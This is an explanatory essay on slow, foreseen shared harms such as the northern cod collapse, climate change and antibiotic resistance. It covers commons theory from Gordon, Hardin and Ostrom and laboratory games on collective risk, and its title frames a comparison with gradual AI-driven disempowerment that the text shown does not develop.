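# Slow shared harms that societies foresaw and failed to stop, and whether AI-driven disempowerment resembles them

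## What is a slow, visible, shared harm, and what counts as failing to stop it?

Overfishing, global warming and the loss of effective antibiotics are well-documented examples of slow, visible, shared harms. They are slow because the damage builds up over years or decades, with each year adding only a little. They are visible because researchers can measure the damage before the worst of it arrives. They are shared because a great many people contribute to the damage through ordinary activity and a great many are harmed by it. Economists, political scientists and historians have long studied why societies let such harms continue after credible people had described them in print. More recently, some AI researchers have argued that a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems could be another such harm.

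An early warning is the first credible, published statement that a practice causes or will cause a particular harm. Much of the evidence comes from three cases with early warnings and long records.

Northern cod is a stock of Atlantic cod off Newfoundland and Labrador that once supported one of the world's great fisheries. In 1986, three biologists working for inshore fishermen argued that the Canadian government was overestimating how many fish remained. The government closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. It reopened a small commercial fishery in 2024, when the stock was still far below its size in the 1960s.

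Scientific advisers warned US president Lyndon Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas could change the climate in harmful ways. The world is now roughly 1.4°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). In its latest annual assessment, covered in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNEP also considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the limit named in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

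Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the evolved ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that doses too small to kill bacteria would breed resistant ones. Resistant bacteria now cause more than a million deaths a year.

Dating a warning takes some judgement, because people often know of an effect before anyone calls it a harm. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he expected the milder climate to benefit people. Scientists also knew of antimicrobial resistance more than a century ago, under the name "drug fastness" (Hoffman, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020, *Governing the Global Antimicrobial Commons*). The dates above mark statements about harm, because counting from when people first knew of an effect would lengthen the apparent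 delay without showing that anyone ignored a warning.

### Commons, public goods and costs that land on others

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and each use leaves less for others. Hot water in a shared house is an example, because housemates cannot easily keep each other out of the shower and every long shower leaves less for the next person. A public good is just as hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. For example, a street lamp lights the pavement as well for ten passers-by as for one.

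An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who decides on it, such as bonfire smoke that drifts over the neighbours' washing. Free-riding means benefiting from other people's restraint or contributions without holding back or contributing oneself, as when someone listens every day to a donation-funded radio station but never donates.

Two properties distinguish the main types of goods. Rivalry is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others, and excludability is how easily an owner or authority can keep people from using the good.

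| | Rival: use leaves less for others | Non-rival: use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude users** | Common-pool resources: fish stocks, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, the effectiveness of antibiotics | Public goods: street lighting, national defence, weather forecasts |
| **Easy to exclude users** | Private goods: bread, clothing, a packet of tablets | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

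Fish are the easiest to classify. Two boats cannot land the same cod, and keeping boats off a wide stretch of ocean is expensive. But coastal states now control fishing out to 200 nautical miles and can keep foreign fleets away, so excludability is a matter of degree, and law can change it.

In the atmosphere, the resource people use up is the room left for greenhouse gases before warming passes a given level, not the air itself. Under any fixed limit, each tonne one country emits leaves one tonne less for the others, unless someone later removes it from the air. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate come to about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to UNEP figures in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

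An antibiotic tablet is a private good, because a pharmacist can refuse to sell it and two patients cannot swallow the same one. The drug's power to kill bacteria, however, is a common-pool resource. Each course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones freer to multiply, so everyone who uses the drug makes it less effective (Giubilini, 2019, *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons*). This is true even when the prescription is medically justified. The externality is the loss of effectiveness that falls on later patients and that the decision to prescribe leaves out.

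The "tragedy of the commons" in Giubilini's title is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's phrase for a pasture that herdsmen ruin because each gains by adding cattle. Giubilini sees two differences between antibiotic use and the pasture. First, part of the harm can fall on the user, because a patient who takes antibiotics may then carry resistant bacteria that make a later treatment fail. Second, one person's contribution is not always negligible, since any patient may pass a resistant strain to others.

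Specialists disagree about how often the tragedy occurs. *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons* surveyed about 1,500 people, and nearly half of the infectious disease experts among them believed that antibiotic use typically ends in such a tragedy. Mathematical models had only rarely produced that result. The models may lack something that the experts know, or the experts may be too quick to see a familiar pattern. Either way, the placement in the table still holds, because it requires only that use diminishes the resource and that it is difficult to exclude users, not that users end up ruining themselves.

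The label can also hide other parts of a problem. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2022), in *A Pandemic Instrument Can Start Turning Collective Problems into Collective Solutions*, treat antimicrobial effectiveness as a common-pool resource but warn against seeing antimicrobial resistance only in those terms. Millions of people still cannot get antibiotics that would save them, drug companies have little incentive to develop new ones, and poor sanitation causes preventable infections. A policy that only restricted antibiotic use would keep the drugs effective but fail many of the people who need them.

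The people who cause a shared harm do not always suffer from it, so this has to be checked in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classes climate change as a free-rider problem between nations. Nations last for centuries, and all of them will end up worse off than if they had all cut emissions. But individuals who are old and rich today pass most of the harm from their emissions to people who are young, poor or not yet born, and may not suffer from it themselves. For them, cutting emissions would be a sacrifice, and they would gain nothing from cuts made by others.

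### Predicted, measured, understood, accepted

Saying that a society "saw" a harm coming can mean several things. Someone may have predicted it, which takes only a published argument. Researchers may have measured it by counting fish, sampling air or testing bacteria year after year. The public may have understood it, which means that people know roughly what is happening, what causes it and how it relates to them. A patient can have heard of antibiotic resistance without knowing that their own antibiotics add to it. And decision-makers may have accepted responsibility for fixing it, as shown by a budget, a deadline or a law.

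A society can have some of these without the others, in almost any combination. The Canadian government had accepted responsibility for northern cod and set the catch limits itself, but it relied on misleading measurements. People predicted antibiotic resistance long before they could measure it well. Weldon and colleagues note that the world still had no standardised surveillance framework in 2022, so nobody could properly compare resistance and drug use across countries. Many health ministries have accepted responsibility for part of the problem, but no institution is in charge of the common pool. Policies against resistance, as Hoffman and colleagues describe them, have mostly tried to change the behaviour of patients and prescribers within one country or sector, while resistance genes travel between countries, farms and hospitals.

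Climate change is the best measured of the three harms, but acceptance of it comes and goes. The United States formally withdrew from the Paris Agreement, and its president, Donald Trump, has called climate change a hoax; its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, NDTV reports. Other governments have accepted the goal more readily than their own part in reaching it, so signing a target is weak evidence of acceptance in the sense that matters here. National pledges, if fully carried out, would cut global emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, while UNEP's pathway for exceeding 1.5°C by as little as possible requires a 45% cut.

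### Stopped, corrected late or in part, not corrected

The response lag is the time between an early warning and the first measure that substantially reduces the harm. For northern cod, it was six years, from the biologists' review in 1986 to the closure of the fishery in 1992. That is quick for environmental policy but was too slow for the cod, so a lag has to be judged against the speed of the harm. For climate change, the lag depends on what counts as a substantial reduction. Emissions in 2025 were so close to those of 2024 that UNEP could not tell whether they were rising or falling. On a strict reading, the lag is already more than sixty years and has not ended.

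Outcomes fall into three grades. A harm is stopped if measures take hold before most of the foreseeable damage occurs and the cause disappears or nearly disappears, as happened when governments phased out the gases that were thinning the ozone layer. It is corrected late or in part if measures reduce it substantially, but only after great damage or with much of the cause still in place. It is not corrected if it continues roughly as it would have without any measures. The overfishing of northern cod was corrected late. Climate change probably counts as partly corrected. Antimicrobial resistance comes closest to "not corrected" worldwide, although some countries have done much better than others.

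These grades depend mostly on the phrase "would have taken anyway." To say that a society failed, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had responded, which cannot be observed. The outcome alone does not show whether a response helped, because a bad outcome might have been worse without it and an improvement might have happened anyway.

Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. If the earlier rate had continued for another ten years, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion. The gap of five to six billion tonnes is a crude estimate of the effect of slower growth in emissions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of climate policy. Economic growth, fuel prices and the falling cost of solar panels also affect emissions, and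 policy accounts for only some of that fall in cost.

A better comparison uses projections made at the time. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, which summarises UNEP's 2025 report. UNEP now expects up to 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue. *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) covers the 2026 report's findings that coal and oil supply has grown more slowly since Paris than forecasters projected, and that climate policies have cut emissions in many places. This is fair evidence that the world is on a less harmful course than it would have been with no response.

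It is uncertain how much less harmful the outcome will be, because projections also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's effort. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, and *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, mentions changes in method that account for 0.1°C. The gap between pledges and policies seems to have narrowed in the 2026 report, but Mail & Guardian explains that this is largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the US withdrawal.

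Emissions can fall for reasons unrelated to climate warnings, so a fall alone doesn't show that a society is acting to stop the harm. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a drop of 0.4%. Solar and wind power account for part of it, but emissions from oil are falling by 1.9%, probably as a short-term effect of the energy shock from the Iran conflict.

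A sensible standard for antibiotics is whether resistance spreads more slowly than it otherwise would have, and whether new drugs arrive in time to replace the old. Preventing all resistance is impossible, because bacteria evolve in response to any drug that kills them. Total consumption is a poor guide, because a rise can reflect both lives saved and damage to the shared supply of effective drugs. Giubilini cites figures showing that consumption rose by 65% worldwide between 2000 and 2015. The rate of consumption fell by 4% in high-income countries but rose by 77% in low- and middle-income ones, where part of the increase came from sick people gaining access to treatment.

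Even with these allowances, none of the three cases is a success. The cod stock collapsed under government management, warming will pass a limit that governments agreed to pursue, and antibiotic resistance kills many people eight decades after Fleming warned of it. In each case, respected people publicly described the harm while there was still time to prevent much of it. Why didn't their warnings lead to enough action?

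## Why would people who see a shared loss coming go on causing it?

People can fully believe a warning and still do best for themselves by ignoring it. Suppose ten fishers share a bay and each can add one more boat. Each added boat earns its owner 10 a season, but it leaves fewer fish for everyone, so the ten fishers lose 20 in total, or 2 each.

A fisher who adds a boat therefore earns 10 and bears 2 of the damage, for a net gain of 8. The gain is the same whatever the others do. If nobody else adds a boat, the fisher ends up with 8 instead of 0. If all nine others add one, the fisher has already lost 18, and adding a boat cuts the loss to 10. So all ten add boats, and each ends the season 10 worse off than if nobody had.

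Economists call this a commons dilemma. Each party gains by using or polluting a shared resource whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. It is a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, which the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) explains with two partners in crime. Each does better by informing on the other, so both inform and serve longer sentences than if they had kept silent.

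Now suppose a biologist gives the fishers a perfect forecast that everyone will lose 10 if everyone adds a boat. The forecast changes none of their payoffs, and the calculation above already assumed they knew about this loss. Ostrom (1990) points out in *Governing the Commons* that players in the standard prisoner's dilemma have complete information about the game.

A more alarming forecast may not help either. If each boat cost the group 50 instead of 20, its owner would bear 5 of that, earn 10, and still gain 5 overall. The owner would lose money only if the boat cost the group more than 100, because a tenth of the damage would then exceed the 10 the boat earns. With a million users instead of ten, the damage would have to be more than a million times the owner's earnings.

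Foresight can still help indirectly, by leading the fishers to change the rules. If they agree to fine anyone who adds a boat, any fine above 8 makes holding back the better choice. But setting up the fine is itself a collective problem, because someone has to draft the rule, inspect the harbour and collect the money, and each fisher would rather leave that work to the others.

*Hobbes's difficult idea*, a post by the philosopher Joseph Heath on the blog In Due Course, describes what happens when campaigners overlook this logic. When their warnings about a harm change nothing, they conclude that people haven't grasped how bad it will be, so they warn more loudly, or that an ideology has blinded people, so they attack the ideology. Heath is right that inaction doesn't prove ignorance. But ignorance and ideology can still matter, because a fine needs political support, and people who deny the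 damage will probably oppose it.

Fishers can still face a commons dilemma when some gain more than others from general restraint, as long as all of them gain. But a fisher who will sell up and leave before the damage arrives gains 10 by adding a boat and nothing from the others' restraint. The old and rich emitters in the previous section are in the same position.

### A game that trust can solve

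A small change to the payoffs produces a very different problem. Suppose a supermarket wants to sell the bay's fish as sustainable. It offers a bonus of 12 to each fisher who doesn't add a boat, provided that at least eight of the ten hold back. The table shows what one fisher ends up with in each game.

| Other fishers who add a boat | Without bonus: hold back | Without bonus: add a boat | With bonus: hold back | With bonus: add a boat |
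|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| 9 | −18 | −10 | −18 | −10 |

Without the bonus, adding a boat is better in every row. The bonus makes the best choice depend on what the others do. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if enough others do.

The fishers can still do badly in an assurance game. If each expects the others to add boats, all ten add one and each loses 10, while a fisher who held back alone would lose 18. But if they meet, promise to hold back, and believe one another, each earns 12 and nobody gains by breaking the promise. In the commons dilemma, they could make the same promises, but each would then gain 8 by breaking theirs.

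In a commons dilemma, one party would still gain by going ahead even if everyone else held back, so someone has to change the incentives. In an assurance game, that party would not gain, so reliable information about what others will do may be enough to get everyone to hold back. Information about the harm alone isn't enough in either game, because a fisher who expects others to add boats will add one too.

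### How open access uses up the surplus

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon developed a theory of fisheries that anyone may join. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory to a field study of Prince Edward Island in 1951. Catches there had not risen for years, although the numbers of fishers and traps had grown substantially. Too many people were sharing the same catch, and their incomes were low.

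Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called overexploitation came from the sea yielding no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch left after paying all the costs of fishing, including the crew's normal wages. A newcomer decides whether to join by comparing the average catch per boat with the cost of a boat. But the fishery as a whole gains only what the extra boat adds to the total catch, which is less than the average because other boats would have caught some of its fish.

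Gordon's model has four main equations:

- Fish population: P = a − bL
- Total catch: L = cEP
- Total cost: C = qE
- Surplus: R = L − C

E is the amount of fishing, a is the fish population without any fishing, b is how strongly the catch depletes that population, c is how effectively each unit of fishing catches fish, and q is the cost of each unit of fishing. For illustration, we count fishing in boats, value each unit of fish at 1, and set a = 400, b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 10.

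| Boats | Fish population | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 133 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 30 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

With these numbers, ten boats produce the largest surplus. An eleventh boat would catch about 19 and cost 10, so its owner would gain about 9. But the total catch would rise by only about 9.5, less than the boat costs. Boats keep arriving for the same reason until there are thirty, when each catches just enough to cover its costs and no surplus is left.

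At that point in the example, the fish population is still a quarter of its unfished size, and the catch is higher than with ten boats. Gordon's theory explains why an open fishery makes its users poor, not why fish stocks collapse. Three years later, according to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer connected the model to the growth of fish populations.

Gordon also reasoned, in a passage that Ostrom quotes, that a fish left in the sea is worthless to a fisher who can't be sure of finding it there tomorrow, so no single fisher has a reason to save fish for later. In such a fishery, a believable forecast of scarcity may even make people fish faster.

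Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) brought the argument to a much larger audience. He described a pasture open to all, where each herder gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the harm from overgrazing. Hardin used the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation, his main concern. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that he credited William Forster Lloyd, who had made the same point in lectures in the 1830s.

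Hardin's version became so influential in policy because of his view of the remedies. Ostrom quotes a later article in which he saw only two alternatives to the commons, private enterprise and socialism, and thought that people would have to impose the change with whatever force it took. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's account conceptually flawed because Hardin blames free will in a world of limited capacity, whereas Gordon and other economists had already explained the problem in terms of property rights. The cause determines what has to change. If the problem comes from rights that exclude nobody, people can change those rights without giving up their freedom in general.

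### Commons with rules

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, objected mainly that Hardin had described open access, where anyone may take as much as they like. She pointed out that many real commons belong to a defined group with rules about who may use them and how much each person may take. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had already complained that their colleagues mistook common property for open access.

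Ostrom accepted that the dilemma describes some situations well, but she rejected the assumption that users are stuck in it. Unlike prisoners held by the police, herders and fishers can often change the rules they act under. One of her examples of the mistake is a 1980 speech by Canada's fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, who said that fishers left to their own interests would destroy their neighbours and themselves. Ostrom considered this untrue of Canadian fisheries in general.

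Ostrom also doubted that a central authority would easily do better. Fines work in theory if officials know how much the resource can bear, see every violation and punish only the guilty. Suppose the government fines each fisher in the bay 10 for adding a boat. If inspectors catch every offender, adding a boat leaves the fisher worse off. If they catch only seven in ten, the expected fine is 7, and adding a boat still gains the fisher 1. Ostrom shows the same weakness in an example with two herders and an agency that makes mistakes.

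Her best-known working case is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. Its shared land has stayed productive for centuries. In 1483, residents formed an association to regulate their common mountain pasture, forests and waste land. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not gain the right to use the commons. Under a rule from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half the money. Cheating was easy to spot because villagers had to count the cows on arrival at the pasture to work out each family's share of the cheese.

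Ostrom drew eight design principles from Törbel and other lasting commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. She had local resources in mind, but the right-hand column applies the principles to the atmosphere and antibiotics.

| Ostrom's design principle | How hard it is to meet on a global scale |
|---|---|
| 1. The resource and its rightful users have clear boundaries. | Very hard: every country emits into the same atmosphere, and resistant bacteria cross borders. |
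| 2. Rules on use fit local conditions and the work or money that users contribute. | Hard: countries differ greatly in wealth, need and past use. |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. | Very hard: they include billions of people and those not yet born. |
| 4. Users, or monitors answerable to them, check the resource and people's behaviour. | Feasible for emissions, harder for antibiotic use. |
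| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances. | Very hard: no authority above states can reliably fine them. |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. | Hard: disputes between states are often slow and political. |
| 7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make rules. | Easy between states, which have no government above them. |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation, each within the next. | Partly feasible: local and national bodies exist, but the top layer is weak. |

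Some other Swiss pastures show how the eighth principle can fail. Ostrom reports that overuse was rare in the Alps but occurred where several villages owned and used one pasture without common rules above them. Good rules within each village would not have prevented it. Countries are in much the same position, since even a strict national policy on emissions or antibiotics doesn't bind a country's neighbours. Several other failures in Ostrom's book lacked the seventh principle, because governments did not recognise the users' right to organise.

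Ostrom called her list speculative and did not claim that all eight principles were necessary. She had also chosen her successful cases because they had lasted, so they were a poor test of what made them last. Later researchers checked the principles against many more cases. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that the arrangements they describe are usually absent where management of a commons has failed.

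This is good evidence that rules of this kind are associated with lasting commons, but weaker evidence that the rules preserve them, because a community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after its land. The 2010 review covered management by communities, so it provides little evidence about whether the same rules would work among nearly two hundred states.

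### When the same people meet again

Now suppose the ten fishers hire extra boats by the season, so they face the same choice every year instead of only once. Each holds back as long as everyone has held back before, but adds a boat every season once anyone has broken the agreement. A fisher who breaks it gains 8 in the first season and loses 10 every season after that.

Keeping the agreement is now the better choice for anyone with a little patience. Economists measure patience by how much people discount the future, or how much less weight they give a later gain or loss than the same one today. A fisher gains by breaking the agreement only if they value money in each season at less than about 44% of the same amount one season earlier.

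When fishers share the same waters season after season, the commons dilemma in effect becomes an assurance game. A fisher does best to hold back if the others will hold back as long as everyone does, but to add a boat if they will add boats regardless. So trust and information can matter a great deal in a village, even when a fisher would gain in any single season by adding a boat whatever the others did.

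Patience depends partly on circumstances. In the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied, villagers expected their children and grandchildren to inherit the land, so they had good reason to look after it. When outsiders can take whatever the users of a resource leave behind, those users value the future much less.

The threat also depends on people noticing when someone breaks the agreement. If the other fishers take five seasons to find out, the cheat collects 8 five times before the punishment begins. Fishers will now keep to the agreement only if they value next season's money at 85% or more of this season's, and that percentage rises the longer cheating stays hidden.

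Many models of repeated play assume that everyone learns without effort what the others did last time. Ostrom found that people in real commons work hard to get this information, and that well-designed rules make it easier to get. In some irrigation systems, farmers take turns using the water, and the next farmer in line waits nearby, so neither can easily steal time from the other. People who check on their neighbours also learn whether they can safely keep to the rules themselves.

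All of this is harder in large groups. If each fisher has a 1% chance a year of breaking the agreement through error or hardship, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of at least one breach each year. In a group of a thousand, a breach is almost certain, and a policy of punishing everyone forever after any breach would soon destroy the agreement. Each person's contribution is also harder to notice in a large group, which is one reason the economist Mancur Olson doubted that large groups would act on their common interests.

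Real communities can be more forgiving than the fishers in this example. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the shared forest. At night, people cut trees they had no right to take. But they took only what they desperately needed, and witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and believed the trouble would pass. The commons survived, and Ostrom took this as evidence that cooperation doesn't require perfect compliance, as long as people think the breaches are temporary and won't destroy the resource.

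Repeated play helps least when the people who cause a harm never interact with those who suffer it. States can respond to one another's conduct year after year, which gives them a way to enforce treaties. But people born in 2060 can't retaliate against those who emitted carbon dioxide in 2026.

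## Do people in experiments prevent a loss they are told about?

The ten fishers in the bay cared only about their own earnings. Real people are often more generous, and they sometimes misjudge their own interests. To see how real groups behave, researchers have paid volunteers to play games in which a group can prevent a loss if enough members give something up. The players learn the rules, the odds and the size of the loss in advance and have little reason to doubt them, so when a group fails, disbelief is unlikely to be the reason.

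### When everyone may lose their savings

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that most later experiments build on. Six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, they anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they faced a known risk of losing it all. The risk was 90%, 50% or 10%, and ten groups played at each level.

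| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's average earnings if all give €20 | Each player's average earnings if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, a group earns more on average by ignoring the danger, so the failures in the bottom row aren't mistakes. At 50%, paying and not paying earn the same on average. Prevention is clearly worth its price only at 90%, and half the groups still failed there, though narrowly. With only ten groups, the true success rate at that risk could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

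The 90% game is partly an assurance game. If the other five players have given €100 between them, the sixth is better off giving the last €20 than facing a 90% risk of losing €40. But a player who expects the others to cover the gap is even better off giving nothing, so everyone has a reason to wait and see whether somebody else will pay.

In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) tested whether groups do better if they suffer some of the damage along the way. They used 90 groups of students in Nottingham. Thirty groups played the 90% game with £40 each, and a majority reached the target. The other sixty also lost money if they were behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In half of these groups, each player lost £1 every time. In the other half, the losses rose from £1 to £4, £8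 and £16.

Meeting the interim targets cost nothing extra, because the money counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups facing small losses, and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses, met all four. Contributions tended to rise shortly before a loss was due and fall afterwards. Groups facing interim losses reached the final target about as often as groups without them, but samples of thirty groups are too small to detect anything but a large difference.

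Success depended more on who was in the group. Of the 540 players, 190 gave less than their £20 share, and the others usually made up the shortfall. In one group, two players gave £40 and £28 to make up for four who had given too little. When too many players gave less than their share, the rest couldn't make up the difference.

Milinski and Innocenti call the low contributors "extortioners". The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes them as a fixed type whom nobody can discipline, making up around 40% of participants in this and other studies. The experiment doesn't fully support that description. The share here was 35%, and the label covers anyone who gave less than £20 in total, including a player who gave £18. Players also had no way to punish one another, so the game couldn't test whether punishment would have worked. The results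 do provide good evidence that people's first-round choices predict how much they give overall.

### When the reward comes later

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, varied when the benefit of success would arrive. Six players again had €40 each and a target of €120, but a successful group also earned a bonus of €45 per player. Some groups would receive it the next day, and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later.

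All eleven groups in the oak version missed the target, while the seven-week delay had a weaker effect. The oak version changed who benefited as well as when, so its result doesn't prove that players were impatient. A player who gave €20 in a successful group would end up with €65 if the bonus was in cash, but only €20 if it was spent on trees. Giving nothing would leave that player with €40. The seven-week version is therefore the cleaner test of delay.

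Players gave a surprising amount in those circumstances, and one group reached €116. In *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (2013), Jacquet sees some promise in this, because the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that prompting players to think about how they would be remembered made them less inclined to neglect future beneficiaries.

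### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, players knew exactly how much they had to raise. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which some groups knew only that the danger threshold lay within a range. Groups that knew the exact threshold usually stayed on the safe side of it, even if they were unsure how bad the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments, and says catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when the threshold is uncertain.

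The 90% game helps explain why. Suppose the account holds €118 and one player with €22 left must decide whether to add the final €2. If the target is exactly €120, the player should clearly pay, because paying guarantees €20, while refusing leaves a 10% chance of keeping €22, worth €2.20 on average.

If the target could instead be anywhere between €80 and €160, with every amount equally likely, the same €2 raises the chance of success only from 47.5% to 50%. Paying is then worth €11 to the player on average, and refusing is worth about €11.60. The uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a commons dilemma, because the player does better by refusing but the group as a whole would gain from the payment, which would be worth 45 cents to each of the other five if they each have €20 left.

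On this evidence, better estimates of where a threshold lies could increase cooperation a great deal, but better estimates of the damage beyond it would have little effect. Even an uncertain threshold helped in later work by Barrett and Dannenberg, where players contributed more when a catastrophe might occur at an unknown point than when the damage rose gradually. *Threshold uncertainty* suggests that talk of "dangerous" climate change may therefore have made countries cut emissions more than they otherwise would have, though still not enough.

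### When the people who lose aren't there

Future generations can't bargain with people alive today or punish them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues reproduced this by having groups of five play one after another. Each group, or "generation", received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

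Each version of the experiment began with twenty pools. When players chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but a minority of heavy users caused most of the depletion. Only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth.

The researchers then had each group vote on how much everyone should take. Each member proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All twenty pools survived in every generation, even though a selfish player would propose the maximum, because a generation gains nothing from its own restraint.

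The voting rule itself accounts for much of this. If 68% of people are moderate users, a random group of five has only about a 15% chance of containing no heavy users, but an 81% chance of containing at least three moderate users, enough to win the vote. Voting also seems to have reassured people who would hold back only if others did. The share proposing 10 units or fewer rose to 88%, which makes a moderate majority almost certain.

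The vote rarely preserved the pool unless it bound everyone. In another version, a vote among three members bound only those three, and the other two took what they liked. When the researchers simulated 10,000 pools from the players' decisions, 1.5% lasted fifteen generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. Hauser and colleagues liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that was only partially binding.

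Later experiments tested other ways of protecting the next group. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), members of a generation could punish one another in a similar game. Without punishment, groups rarely contributed enough to help later generations, and allowing it only partly solved the problem. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of receiving the resource again themselves. They did not if they also heard recordings of people chatting, perhaps because the sound made the group feel larger.

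*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member acted as a deputy for future generations.

### Talk and punishment

In theory, unenforced promises should not change how people act in a commons dilemma they face only once. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in a laboratory game modelled on shared resources such as fisheries. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, others could pay to fine members who took too much, and others could do both.

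Groups did considerably better when they could talk, even without fines, especially if they could talk again between rounds. Fines without talk were a poor substitute, because their cost used up much of what the group gained from restraint. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best. This is strong evidence that people can be held to their promises without an outside authority, at least in small groups whose members can see how much the group is taking.

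*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that exchanging messages about mood and prospects in the climate game helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group fell behind, but did not sway committed free riders. Communication may therefore achieve more by keeping willing contributors from giving up than by persuading the unwilling.

### From six players to states and industries

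*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate cooperation. The most common setting was a laboratory, and 92 studies used only students. Just 21 recruited people with a particular connection to the problem, such as climate policymakers or workers in affected industries.

Small stakes are probably not the main weakness of these experiments. Hauser and colleagues paid players no more than $1.50 each, but they cite earlier experiments in which people were about as generous online as in laboratories with stakes roughly ten times higher. Short sessions aren't a fatal flaw either. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two experiments in Spain that ran for 28 days, with one round a day. Habits and expectations can develop in that time, but it is too short to study changes that take years,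 such as the ageing of a fishing fleet or a government's defeat in an election.

A bigger problem is that many of the games ask players to donate money, while most real emissions cuts involve giving up something profitable or convenient, which may feel quite different. People gave money to a common fund in 107 of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed, and only 31 used games about taking from a shared resource. The games also usually start from scratch, whereas countries come to negotiations with power stations already built and after decades of mistrust.

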